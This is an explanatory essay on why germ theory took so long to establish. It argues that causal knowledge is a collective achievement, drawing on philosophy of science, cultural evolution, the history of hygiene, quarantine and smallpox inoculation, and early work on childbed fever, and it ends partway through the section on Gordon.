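# Causal knowledge as a collective achievement: germ theory, hygiene and what one person can work out

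## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Germ theory is the view that particular living microbes cause particular infectious diseases. For example, one bacterium causes cholera and another causes tuberculosis. Scientists in Europe established the theory between roughly the 1860s and the 1890s. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) dates anatomically modern humans to around 200,000 years ago. So for more than 99.9 per cent of that time nobody had an established germ theory, although infection killed a large share of all the children ever born. A few generations later, belief in germs is close to universal wherever children go to school, and a five-year-old can tell you that germs are why you wash your hands.

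Before germ theory, educated Europeans mostly explained epidemics by miasma, bad air thought to rise from decay, marshes and filth. Contagion was the older rival idea that a disease passes from one person or object to another. People variously took the agent to be a poison, a vapour or a kind of seed. The two ideas could be combined, since a sick person's breath might foul the air of a room. Germ theory adds to contagion the claims that the agent is alive, that it multiplies, and that each disease has its own.

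### The argument

One explanation for the long wait and the quick spread is that causal knowledge of this kind is a collective achievement. Many people produce it over long periods, by observing, experimenting and building models, and individuals then inherit it. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People with brains like ours have existed for something like 200,000 years.
2. They suffered from infections throughout and had every motive to find the cause.
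3. Until the nineteenth century none of them arrived at a well-supported germ theory.
4. Today ordinary people, small children included, know that germs cause infections, and hardly any of them worked it out.
5. So a difference in reasoning ability does not explain why we know and they did not.
6. What did change was the stock of observations, instruments, experiments and concepts that a person inherits, and many people built that stock.

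The conclusion is that knowledge of such causes is the work of many people over a long time. The usual second conclusion is that whether a person knows a cause is weak evidence of how well they reason.

The premise about brains is fairly safe. Scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, but the main work on germ theory was over by then. The inference from it to a collective stock of knowledge is easier to challenge. A lack of microscopes might explain part of the delay, but not all of it, because the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through his lenses in the 1670s, about two centuries before the main work on germ theory. The theory may also have needed a very rare mind. In that case, the discovery could belong to a few individuals even if average ability stayed flat for 200,000 years. Whether that counts against the claim depends on how strictly one defines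 "collective".

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that individuals discover causes and society stores and spreads that knowledge. A discoverer looks at the evidence, sees what causes what, and tells people. Everyone after that knows it by testimony, which means they learned it by being told. Almost nobody denies this version, which allows that a rare individual could discover a cause and know the whole argument for it.

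A stronger version is that the work of discovery is itself divided among people, so that no one person ever holds all the evidence. The best-known argument for taking this seriously is in the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). It considers a layman, B, who believes something because an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the inquiry, and may be unable to do it or to assess or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, provided B has good reasons to think that A did the work. If it were not, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each would hold the evidence for a smaller fraction of what they believe.

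Experts are in B's position too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then split the analysis, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig argues that either individuals can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows the result.

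Hardwig holds that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the proposition itself. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replies that they are. In probability theory, evidence for one claim does not always support a second claim that the first one supports, but some theorems state when it does. Moretti uses one of them to argue that an expert's testimony raises the probability of what the expert asserts. That seems right, and it gives the layman more evidence than Hardwig allowed. It is a weaker objection to the stronger version of the claim, because B's evidence still depends on A's, as Hardwig noted in a footnote anticipating the objection.

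Hardwig's physicists were all working on one experiment. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a whole community should divide itself among rival approaches, and found that what is rational for each scientist can be bad for the group. In the central example of *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990), chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule, and they have two methods. Everyone agrees that one is more promising, so every chemist, being rational, picks it, and nobody tries the other.

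Kitcher puts numbers on the waste. Suppose that *n* chemists using a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance that the method would work given unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly extra hands help. Suppose also, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on the better method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

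and some chemists should work on the worse method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Take twenty chemists, *k* = 0.1, and methods with prospects of 0.6 and 0.3. If all twenty use the better method, they succeed with a probability of about 52 per cent. If seven of them move to the worse one, the figure rises to about 59 per cent, although each of the seven is now doing something that looks individually foolish.

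Kitcher's historical cases follow the same pattern. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010), grants, prizes and prestige help to spread researchers across competing theories without explicit coordination. The model shows why a divided community can do better than a uniform one, but historians would have to establish whether a particular discovery, germ theory included, came about that way.

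In the strongest version of the claim, people inherit both answers to causal questions and ways of getting them, such as controlled comparison and statistics. O'Madagain and Tomasello write that scientists now use statistical tools so complicated that arguably no individual could have invented them in one lifetime. They also describe how explanations improve over generations. For example, one generation thinks that arrows with hawk feathers fly well because hawks are fast. Someone in the next generation notices that the feathers take a helical shape on the shaft, and that twisted turkey feathers work even better.

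Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, explains the need for such tools by the kind of feedback a cause gives. Nettles sting at once and nearly every time, so anyone can learn about them alone. Tobacco harms slowly and only some of the time, and for decades people discounted the link with cancer because they could think of a heavy smoker who had reached old age. Without statistics, individuals are poor at identifying causes of this kind.

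McCauley (2013), in *Scientific Method as Cultural Innovation*, extends the point from statistics to science as a whole. A researcher has to know the current theories to recognise what counts as evidence. Anyone can see that the islands in a chain differ in size, height and volcanic activity, but without the theory of plate tectonics the pattern is not evidence of anything. Researchers also need records, instruments, mathematics, and other people who will criticise their work publicly, and these depend on writing and long schooling. McCauley counts only a handful of societies that have sustained science of this kind, and it could vanish again. The observatory and school at Marāgha, in medieval Persia, thrived for about sixty years and then fell into disrepair.

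The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that culture builds some of the mechanisms we think with. The *Précis of cognitive gadgets* describes imitation, mindreading (working out what others think) and language as "gadgets", specialised mental mechanisms that children assemble from general ones using information from the people around them. Literacy is the clearest example, since no one has genes specifically for reading. Heyes also counts causal reasoning as a gadget. She still gives genes a role. *The cultural evolution of teaching* lists a "genetic starter kit" that includes social tolerance, attention to other people and a greater capacity for associative learning. Critics call the theory premature and cite evidence that imitation and mindreading are partly heritable. One can accept that statistics is culturally inherited without accepting Heyes's theory.

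The last two of these claims are partly independent, so the three are only loosely different strengths of one claim. A lone inquirer with inherited statistics might hold all the evidence for a discovery, while a team might divide the evidence among its members and use only ordinary good sense.

### Individual intelligence or inherited culture

Some psychologists emphasise the individual. The anthropologist Irven DeVore and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and Pinker (2010) developed the idea in *The Cognitive Niche*. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which take many generations to change. Humans get around these defences by reasoning about cause and effect. They use mental models of the world to devise a trap or a way to remove a poison, and they can adjust it within a lifetime.

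Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognize an active burrow by the insects hovering at its mouth. They burn crusts of old termite nest to smoke out the armadillo, watch where smoke rises to find the other exits, and seal those. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first try. By Pinker's own account, some of this was tradition, but the hunters improvised some of it.

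Developmental psychologists offer a different kind of support. Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Patricia Kuhl have called babies "scientists in the crib", and McCauley cites experiments in which three- and four-year-olds drew causal conclusions from evidence that was only probabilistic.

Pinker does not think that modern science comes naturally. He says that people's untutored understanding of biology relies on essences and vital forces, and that "some humans" invented the components of modern knowledge while all humans can learn them. He also gives sharing a large role, since language lets a speaker share know-how without losing it. His position is consistent with the weakest version of the collective claim, but he disagrees with the stronger versions about where the causal insight comes from.

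Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think that this overrates individuals. They hypothesize that humans succeed because they learn from one another so well that knowledge accumulates, until people have tools and practices that no individual could invent in a lifetime. This is usually called cumulative culture. Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a millennium. Franklin's men had two years to learn how to feed themselves, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik about skin clothing, sealing and dog sleds, and survived.

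Franklin's crew is imperfect evidence because the men had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and a big naval crew is hard to feed in country where the local people lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered that these things existed and needed them, but could not recreate them for some forty years. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. This shows that one small community could not reinvent these tools and boats in two generations, but not that no individual ever could.

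Boyd and colleagues also have a theoretical objection to the idea that culture merely spreads the effort of discovery across many people. In their models, copiers multiply because they avoid the effort of learning for themselves. But as copiers become more common, they more often copy each other, and their information becomes more outdated as conditions change. Copying spreads until its errors cancel the benefit of the saved effort, and the population then does no better than one in which nobody copies. For culture to help, it has to improve knowledge as well as spread it. That can happen if people copy only when learning alone is hard, add small improvements to what they inherit, or copy whoever succeeds.

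Copying successful people takes very little understanding. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, it tapers less, and he lashes the sinew with a different plait. Only the plait matters, but if you copy all three features, your bow improves without your knowing which one made the difference.

The two hypotheses therefore predict different things about what users of a technique know. If individual insight drives invention, people who learn a technique should also learn why it works. If Boyd and colleagues are right, people will often have no idea why a step is there. They cite Fijian women who share taboos on eating certain fish in pregnancy. The taboos do protect them from toxins, but the women give quite different reasons for them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell why the steps work. His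 main example, in an extract in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the acute symptoms, so a mother who took that short cut would see nothing wrong until her family fell ill years later.

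The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a later statement of the cultural view, gives individual intelligence a key role: fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, achieves more than any single genius. Experimenters have since tested a version of this with chains of participants who each inherit the previous one's design. Germ theory also fits the manioc pattern badly because it is an explicit explanation, and an account of how practices improve without understanding does not yet explain how understanding itself improves.

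### A vocabulary for causes

A causal model represents what produces what, well enough to predict what happens if you change something. A baker has one if they know that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen and doesn't rise at all without yeast. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a cause brings about its effect. Dough rises because yeast cells feed on its sugars and give off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. People baked leavened bread for thousands of years with a decent causal model but without knowing the mechanism.

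A necessary cause is one without which the effect never occurs. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a candle to burn. A sufficient cause always produces the effect. Cutting the power to a house is sufficient to put out a mains lamp, but it is not necessary, because the bulb can also fail. The tuberculosis bacterium is necessary for tuberculosis but not sufficient, since most people who carry it never fall ill. Anyone who expects a cause to be sufficient will take these healthy carriers as evidence that the bacterium does not cause the disease.

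Confounding occurs when a comparison misleads because the groups differ in something besides the suspected cause. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer than people who do not, because more of them smoke. In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher expose similar groups to different conditions. If a power cut hits one side of a street in July and the milk goes off only on that side, the neighbours have evidence that refrigeration keeps milk fresh. Boyd and colleagues use the term for their Arctic cases, but the requirement that the groups be similar is hard to apply to Franklin's sailors.

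The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for finding causes in *A System of Logic* (1843). Three of them matter most here, and all three can be applied to a picnic after which several guests fall ill. The method of agreement is to look for what the cases have in common. The potato salad was the only food that all the sick guests ate. The method of difference is to compare a case where the effect occurs with a case where it doesn't, when the two are otherwise alike in every respect but one. Two sisters ate the same lunch, except that one skipped the salad, and only she stayed well. The method of concomitant variation is to check whether the effect changes with the amount of the suspected cause, such as whether guests who took second helpings of the salad were sicker.

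The method of difference is the logic of a controlled experiment, and it is only as reliable as the match between the cases being compared. If the sister who skipped the salad also arrived late and missed an hour in the sun, the comparison is confounded. Mill himself saw that the method of agreement fails when one effect has several possible causes. Some of the guests, for example, may have caught a stomach bug at home. All three methods also test only causes that somebody has already thought of. The guests can use them to trace the illness to the potato salad, but they won't learn that the host cut up raw chicken and then used the same knife on the potatoes unless someone thinks to ask how the salad was prepared.

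## What people did about infection before germ theory

People who had never heard of germs kept away from rotting meat, made the sick live outside the camp and held plague ships offshore. Some of these precautions worked well, and people had causal models of infection that were good enough for some purposes. But they lacked a reliable way to find out which precautions worked.

### Disgust and the oldest hygiene

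In *Dirt, disgust and disease* (2007), the hygiene researcher Valerie Curtis defines hygiene as the behaviours animals use to avoid infection. By that definition, it is much older than humans. Insects that live in colonies deal with their own waste, crustaceans avoid sick members of their species, and grazing animals feed away from dung. Curtis argues that natural selection favoured such behaviour and that disgust drives it in humans. A second article, *A natural history of hygiene* (2007), adds that people practised hygiene before religions, social codes and the sciences supplied reasons for it.

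The main evidence that disgust evolved to protect people from infection is that what disgusts them tends to be what infects them. In *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* (2011), Curtis, de Barra and Aunger list bodily wastes, spoiled food, sick people and corpses among the things that seem to disgust people everywhere. In a web survey, 38,845 people rated pictures such as a sick person or a plate of what looked like bodily fluids on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages for different continents ranged only from 3.77 to 3.94. Nearly all of these people had presumably heard of germs, so we can't tell from the survey whether their disgust evolved or came from a modern education. Texts written before germ theory are more helpful. The Laws of Manu, Hindu scripture from around 200 BCE, list twelve impurities of the body to avoid, including blood, urine, faeces and mucus from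 the nose.

Disgust also adjusts to local conditions, through learning that requires no idea of what a germ is. People who fall ill after a meal often can't face that food again. Someone who has tasted lumpy milk finds the sight of it disgusting. Disgust also spreads by touch, which is close to the idea of contagion. A pen that has been on a toilet seat becomes disgusting although it looks the same, and it stays that way until someone washes it or enough time passes.

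The anthropologist Mary Douglas, by contrast, defined dirt as whatever fails to fit a culture's way of classifying the world, which makes disgust a product of culture. Curtis and colleagues reply that rats make a characteristic gaping face after eating something noxious, and that this reaction depends on the same brain region as in humans. Both sides could be partly right, because the Laws of Manu also treat people whose work brings them into contact with impure substances as a polluted caste, which an evolved aversion to faeces doesn't explain by itself.

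If disgust protects people, those who are easily disgusted should catch fewer infections. An earlier study found some sign of this, but *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* did not. The result is evidence against disgust giving much protection in those villages today. Disgust may still have protected people in the distant past, which is what the evolutionary claim depends on.

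Disgust can only react to what people can sense. Clear water can carry cholera and a healthy-looking cook can carry typhoid, while a harmless deformity can provoke disgust. Local habit also overrides disgust. Curtis and colleagues cite a review of studies in 11 countries in which, on average, only 17 per cent of people washed their hands with soap after defecating. People often explained that "it is not what we do around here".

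### Washing, isolation and quarantine

Virginia Smith's *Clean* (2007) describes how people gradually added customs to animal grooming from the late Neolithic onwards. Many of these customs were religious. According to Curtis and colleagues, Egyptian priests washed from head to foot twice every day and twice every night. Greek rites cleansed people of the pollution of childbirth, death, sex and murder. Islam requires washing after defecation and before prayer. The same idea of purity covered washing that removes pathogens, such as after contact with faeces or a corpse, and washing that does not, such as after a murder. People who followed the rules could not tell which ones were useful.

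Not every custom favoured washing. Drakman (2025), in *When filth became dangerous*, studied 8,800 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors from 1820 to 1900. The Swedish verb for "to wash" occurs 65 times in them, but only once before the 1840s. Drakman grants that word counts prove little on their own, but the anecdotes are consistent with them. In 1850 the doctor in Wrigstad wrote that he sometimes had to scrape the dirt off young men with an instrument before he could inspect them for the draft. The men said they avoided bathing "to protect themselves from the cold". At that time doctors mostly treated everyday dirt as bad manners, but when fighting an epidemic they washed, aired and fumigated whatever they thought held the miasma or the contagion.

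Keeping away from the sick is also ancient. Leviticus orders people with a skin disease to live alone outside the camp. The Roman historian Livy, quoted in the nineteenth-century review *Medical Jurisprudence*, wrote that nursing and touching the sick spread disease during an epidemic at the siege of Syracuse, a pattern that one attentive person could evidently notice.

*Etymologia* (2013) explains that isolation separates the sick from the healthy, while quarantine separates people who look healthy but may have been exposed. Quarantine is a cleverer idea than isolation because whoever invents it has to suspect that someone who feels fine may be about to fall ill. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced quarantine in 1377. Travellers from plague areas had to spend 30 days in a restricted place on the islands off the city. *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era* adds that citizens who visited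 the isolation area had to stay there for 30 days too, as did anyone who brought food without permission.

Other ports copied Ragusa and lengthened the period to 40 days. *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* (Tognotti, 2013) says that nobody knows why they chose 40. The number may have come from Greek medical writings on acute illness, or from Christ's forty days in the desert, and people thought it was long enough for pestilential air to disperse from bodies and goods. By luck, it was also longer than the incubation period of plague and long enough for infected fleas to die. In Venice, the captain of a suspect ship had to talk to the health magistrate through a window, again because of the bad air, and the window would have protected the magistrate from plague spread by the captain's coughing.

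It is harder to say how many lives these measures saved. *Quinto Tiberio Angelerio and New Measures for Controlling Plague in 16th-Century Alghero* (Bianucci, Benedictow and colleagues, 2013) credits Angelerio, a Sardinian health officer, with saving the districts around Alghero from the plague of 1582–1583. Its evidence comes from medical texts and local documents of the time, which can show what Angelerio ordered but not what would have happened without him. Some measures were also unjust. Tognotti notes that some city-states shut out Jews and people with leprosy along with the merchants.

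When cholera reached Europe in 1830, officials used the same cordons and plague hospitals, but these mostly failed. A cordon can stop a traveller, but it does little about a contaminated river or the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. Sardinia was the only Italian region to escape the cholera of 1835–1836, and it was an island where armed men kept every ship from landing people or goods. Because nobody knew why quarantine had worked against plague, nobody could predict where else it would work. Its failures then persuaded many doctors that cholera did not pass between people at all.

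### What miasma explained

Miasma theory began with a sensible argument. According to the Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece, when many people fall ill with one disease at the same time, the cause should be "that which is most common, and which we all use most", namely the air (quoted in Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). Mill described this kind of reasoning more than two thousand years later as the method of agreement. Its weakness here is that people in one town share many things besides air, including wells and mosquitoes.

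The theory also fitted a lot of what people saw. Fevers were worst near marshes and in summer. Epidemics were worst in the crowded, filthy, foul-smelling districts where the poor lived. People who had never met a sick person fell ill, and disease got past quarantines, which was hard to explain if disease travelled only by contact.

People could use miasma to explain even awkward cases. The Adriatic town of Ravenna stood among marshes and swarmed with mosquitoes, but seems to have had no malaria. The Roman architect Vitruvius, quoted in Micallef's *The Roman fever* (2016), wrote that storms drove seawater into Ravenna's marshes and kept marsh creatures from breeding there, while landlocked marshes stagnated, rotted and gave off pestilential vapours. Micallef also reports a suggestion that Ravenna hid the link between mosquitoes and malaria, because the town had many mosquitoes but no fever.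 Malaria needs mosquitoes to spread, but not every species carries the parasite. Ravenna's probably didn't, and the Romans had no way to tell which species did.

Acting on miasma theory often helped. Jimenez and colleagues say that the Romans drained swamps because of it, which reduced malaria by removing the places where mosquitoes bred. The benefit was probably patchy. Julius Caesar, several popes and Napoleon all failed to drain the Pontine Marshes near Rome, which stayed wet until the 1930s. In the nineteenth century, fear of miasma led reformers to remove waste and build sewers. Florence Nightingale denied that contagion existed, but she reduced infections in hospitals with cleaning, ventilation and more space between the beds.

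The theory that stench causes disease led to bad decisions when the smell and the danger were in different places. Reformers in London built sewers that emptied into the Thames, the source of much of the city's drinking water. Flushing filth into a river makes sense under this theory, and someone who believes it has no particular reason to ask who drinks from the river downstream.

Doctors who saw evidence for both theories could combine them. According to "contingent contagionism", a disease such as cholera might be contagious in foul air but not in clean air. This was partly true, since airborne infections do spread more easily in badly ventilated rooms. But a doctor could infer that the air had been foul whenever people caught the disease from the sick, and clean whenever they didn't. Unless someone could measure the foulness of the air separately, hardly any outbreak could have counted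 against the theory.

### Guesses at invisible living things

A few people guessed something much closer to the truth. In *De Re Rustica*, a dialogue about farming from the first century BCE, the Roman scholar Varro has a speaker warn against building near swamps. The speaker says that as swamps dry, they breed tiny animals "which cannot be seen with the eyes", and that these enter the body through the nose and mouth and cause serious diseases. Another speaker asks what to do if he inherits such a farm, and is told to sell it for whatever he can get, or give it away if he can't.

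Micallef points out that Varro's agents, unlike miasma, are alive. A few generations later, the agricultural writer Columella warned that marshes breed stinging insects and that people catch mysterious diseases there. Micallef says that someone who combined the two accounts could almost reach the modern conclusions that germs cause disease and that mosquitoes spread malaria. That is generous, because it takes hindsight to pick out the right items, and in the same passage Columella also blames the stench of marshes and a plague of swimming and slithering creatures.

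Varro's guess also made no practical difference. The dialogue recommends high ground, sun and a good breeze, because wind blows away noxious gases and any small creatures. A believer in miasma would have chosen the same site. To decide between the two ideas, someone would have had to observe a situation in which they predicted different outcomes.

The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro published a fuller theory in 1546. He wrote that "seeds" of disease pass from person to person by direct contact, indirectly, or at a distance, and he thought contagion at a distance was the strongest. He built on the Greek physician Galen, who had tentatively mentioned such seeds some 1,300 years earlier. Jimenez and colleagues note that Fracastoro's seeds could have been chemicals, although people often credit him with anticipating germ theory.

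In the 1650s August Hauptmann and Athanasius Kircher said that living animalcules cause disease; Kircher was writing about plague. In *Historical Sketch of the Progress of Medicine in the Year 1809*, Royston wrote that Kircher had a "warm imagination" and looked for "the wonderful rather than the useful". This criticism was fair given the evidence available in 1809, because even Leeuwenhoek, with his microscope, had shown only that tiny creatures exist.

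The central idea of germ theory occurred to several people over about 1,700 years, so a shortage of people able to think of it can't explain much of why germ theory took so long. These people could not show that their guess was better than the others, and a reader in 1700 had no more reason to believe Kircher than to believe that bad air caused disease.

### Smallpox inoculation

People used inoculation to protect themselves against smallpox without a theory of germs. An inoculator took a little fluid from a smallpox pustule and put it into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. The person usually had a mild case of smallpox and was then immune for life. Inoculation is older than vaccination, which uses a related and much safer virus.

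Nobody knows who began smallpox inoculation. The medical historian Arthur Boylston counts two firm accounts from the middle of the sixteenth century, one Chinese and one Indian. Dominik Wujastyk disputes the Indian one, because the European who reported it was repeating what he had heard, and the inoculator he named is the mythical founder of Indian medicine. In China the practice became official. A medical encyclopaedia that eighty specialists compiled for the Qianlong emperor in 1742 includes a picture of inoculation with a needle, which the journal Education About Asia reproduces. Inoculation was also widespread in the Ottoman Empire and the Arab world. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, a commentary on early reports to the Royal Society in London, mentions an ambassador from Tripoli who had been inoculated as a child with his seven siblings.

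Europeans and colonists learned of inoculation from people who already used it. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, whose husband was ambassador in Constantinople, had their son inoculated there in 1718. She then had their daughter inoculated in public during the London epidemic of 1721–1722, and according to Nakayama (2023) this set off a rush for inoculation among the nobility. In Boston, the Puritan minister Cotton Mather learned of it from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave. Mather asked him whether he had ever had smallpox. In a letter that History Cooperative quotes, Mather reported that Onesimus answered "both, Yes, and, No", and described an operation that had given him something of the disease and would protect him forever.

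Smallpox returned to Boston in 1721, five years after that letter. Mather urged the town's doctors to try inoculation, and one of them, Zabdiel Boylston, agreed. He began on 26 June with his own young son, according to Mass Moments' *Dr. Boylston Experiments with Smallpox Inoculation*. Other doctors and much of the public were appalled. *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* (Boylston and Williams, 2008) reports that people asked whether inoculation interfered with divine providence, whether it was legal to spread a deadly infection, whether the result was really smallpox, and whether it was any safer than catching the disease naturally.

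Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Yorkshire, saw that counting could settle the last of these. In 1722 he wrote to James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, that 636 of 3,405 people with natural smallpox had died, but none of the sixty he had inoculated. Jurin advertised for more cases, and replies came from physicians, surgeons, apothecaries and lay women all over England. To avoid arguments about how severe a case had been, he recorded only whether the patient lived. By 1726 Jurin and Zabdiel Boylston had both published their totals.

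| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, natural smallpox | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7% |
| Boston, inoculated | 6 | 276 | 2.1% |
| England, natural smallpox | 2,848 | 19,303 | 12.9% |
| England, inoculated | 13 | 611 | 2.1% |

Natural smallpox was six or seven times as deadly as inoculated smallpox in these figures. Opponents soon raised the problem of confounding. They said inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, and so compared a healthy group with everybody else. The title of Boylston's book, which stresses that he inoculated "all sorts of persons", may be a reply to this charge.

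Inoculators' selection of healthier patients probably exaggerated the benefit of inoculation without producing all of it. Suppose that inoculation was no safer than natural smallpox, that healthy Bostonians died of either at the same 2.1 per cent, and that a fifth of the people who caught natural smallpox were too frail for an inoculator to accept. About 65 per cent of those frail people would have had to die to bring the overall death rate from natural smallpox up to 14.7 per cent, which seems too high. Differences in age, wealth and nursing may have exaggerated the benefit further.

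The table also includes only people who had smallpox, whether from inoculation or natural infection, while someone deciding whether to be inoculated might never catch the disease. On the Boston figures, inoculation was worth the risk only if the chance of catching smallpox was above about one in seven. In 1721 the chance was far higher, since nearly 5,800 people fell ill in a town of roughly 11,000. It might have been lower than one in seven in the countryside in a year with few cases.

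Inoculated people had real smallpox and could pass it on to their neighbours. An 1811 letter, *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, recalls an inoculated child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight of them died. William Douglass, Zabdiel Boylston's chief opponent, blamed inoculation for the speed of the whole Boston epidemic, and *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, another letter from 1811, defends him. Douglass pointed out that the epidemic nineteen years earlier had spread slowly and killed fewer than 400 people. This is weak evidence because Boston had grown since then, but inoculated people did infect others, and Jurin's figures did not measure this.

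Even so, the case for inoculation during an epidemic was good, and nobody needed to know what smallpox was to make it. People knew that inoculation protected against smallpox without knowing how, much as bakers used yeast without knowing about yeast cells. But one inoculator could easily treat too few patients to detect the risk. If inoculation really killed 2.1 per cent of patients, an inoculator with sixty patients had about a 28 per cent chance of seeing no deaths. Nettleton could honestly have concluded from his own cases that inoculation was perfectly safe, and pooled reports were needed to show that it sometimes killed.

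### Why one observer is not enough

Inoculation was unusually easy to study. The inoculator chose the day of exposure, nearly every patient became ill soon afterwards, smallpox has a distinctive rash, and inoculated patients died far less often than people who caught smallpox naturally. Most infections are much harder to study. A midwife, for example, might wonder whether something she does causes childbed fever, an infection of the mother after birth. She can't see whether her hands are contaminated. The mother falls ill days later, after several meals and visitors. Most mothers stay well even when the midwife's hands are contaminated. Fever after birth can also have other causes, so some mothers will fall ill even if her hands are clean.

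Jimenez and colleagues show how delay can obscure a cause. Researchers who tried to link mosquitoes to yellow fever kept getting muddled results because they did not know about the incubation period. People also evolved to learn an aversion to a food after a bad meal, but this can't help them avoid infections spread by doorknobs or midwives. The aversion can also attach to a harmless food, as when chemotherapy patients come to loathe whatever they ate before the treatment made them sick.

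In Levy's contrast between nettles and tobacco, childbed fever is therefore like tobacco. Levy thinks culture can solve such problems even without statistics, and cites the indigenous American custom of cooking corn with an alkali, which prevents a disease the cooks had no theory of. Such a custom can spread if the groups that have it do better, or if others copy them.

This process has a mixed record with infection. It may help explain why people in so many cultures wash after touching faeces, but the young men of Wrigstad inherited a custom of staying dirty. Customs about a steady hazard, such as a poison in the staple food, should improve more reliably than customs about plague. Epidemics are rare and irregular, a town's fate depends heavily on its neighbours, and a useless rite will seem to have worked if people perform it as an epidemic is ending.

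A standard formula shows how much evidence a careful observer would need. Suppose that the midwife washes her hands in a new way at some births and keeps to her old way at others, and that the true death rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of births she needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of noticing a difference that does exist.

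If the new method cuts deaths from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0291 = 0.1191, and the squared difference is 0.0049. Since 2.8² is 7.84, *n* is about 190 births in each group. If the method halves deaths from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, *n* rises to about 2,300, mostly because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which is now much smaller. For smallpox inoculation, with the Boston death rates, about 73 people in each group would have been enough.

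A midwife who attends two births a week sees about 100 a year. She would need nearly four years to detect the larger difference, even with careful records and two groups of mothers who were otherwise alike. The smaller one would take her 46 years. If she accepted a false alarm one time in five, she would still need about 1,330 births in each group, or more than 26 years. She also has to suspect the right thing. If she tests twenty habits that make no difference, at the 5 per cent level, she should expect one of them to appear to matter.

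Intelligence would help her choose what to test and keep the comparison fair, but it wouldn't give her more births to observe. A large maternity hospital, such as the one in Vienna in the 1840s, could supply enough in a year. A group of 46 midwives could also supply enough in a year if they agreed on what to record and sent their counts to one person, as Jurin's correspondents had done.

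## Childbed fever in Aberdeen, Boston and Vienna

Between 1795 and 1847, three doctors correctly concluded that birth attendants were carrying childbed fever to the mothers they looked after, but none of them persuaded most of the profession. Their evidence differed greatly, and a sceptical colleague could find a different weakness in each doctor's case.

### Gordon and Holmes

Alexander Gordon, a physician in Aberdeen, Scotland, recorded 77 cases of childbed fever during an epidemic that lasted from December 1789 to March 1792. Of these women, 28 died. He noted who had attended each woman and saw that only the patients of certain midwives and doctors caught the fever. *Selections and Abstracts*, a digest in a later medical journal, quotes his claim that he "could venture to foretell what women would be affected with the disease" once he heard which midwife or nurse would attend them. He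 was right in almost every instance. A successful forecast is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. In his treatise of 1795, Gordon concluded that attendants carried the infection and admitted that he had carried it to many women himself. He told doctors and nurses to wash and to fumigate their clothes, and told families to burn or purify the patient's bedding.

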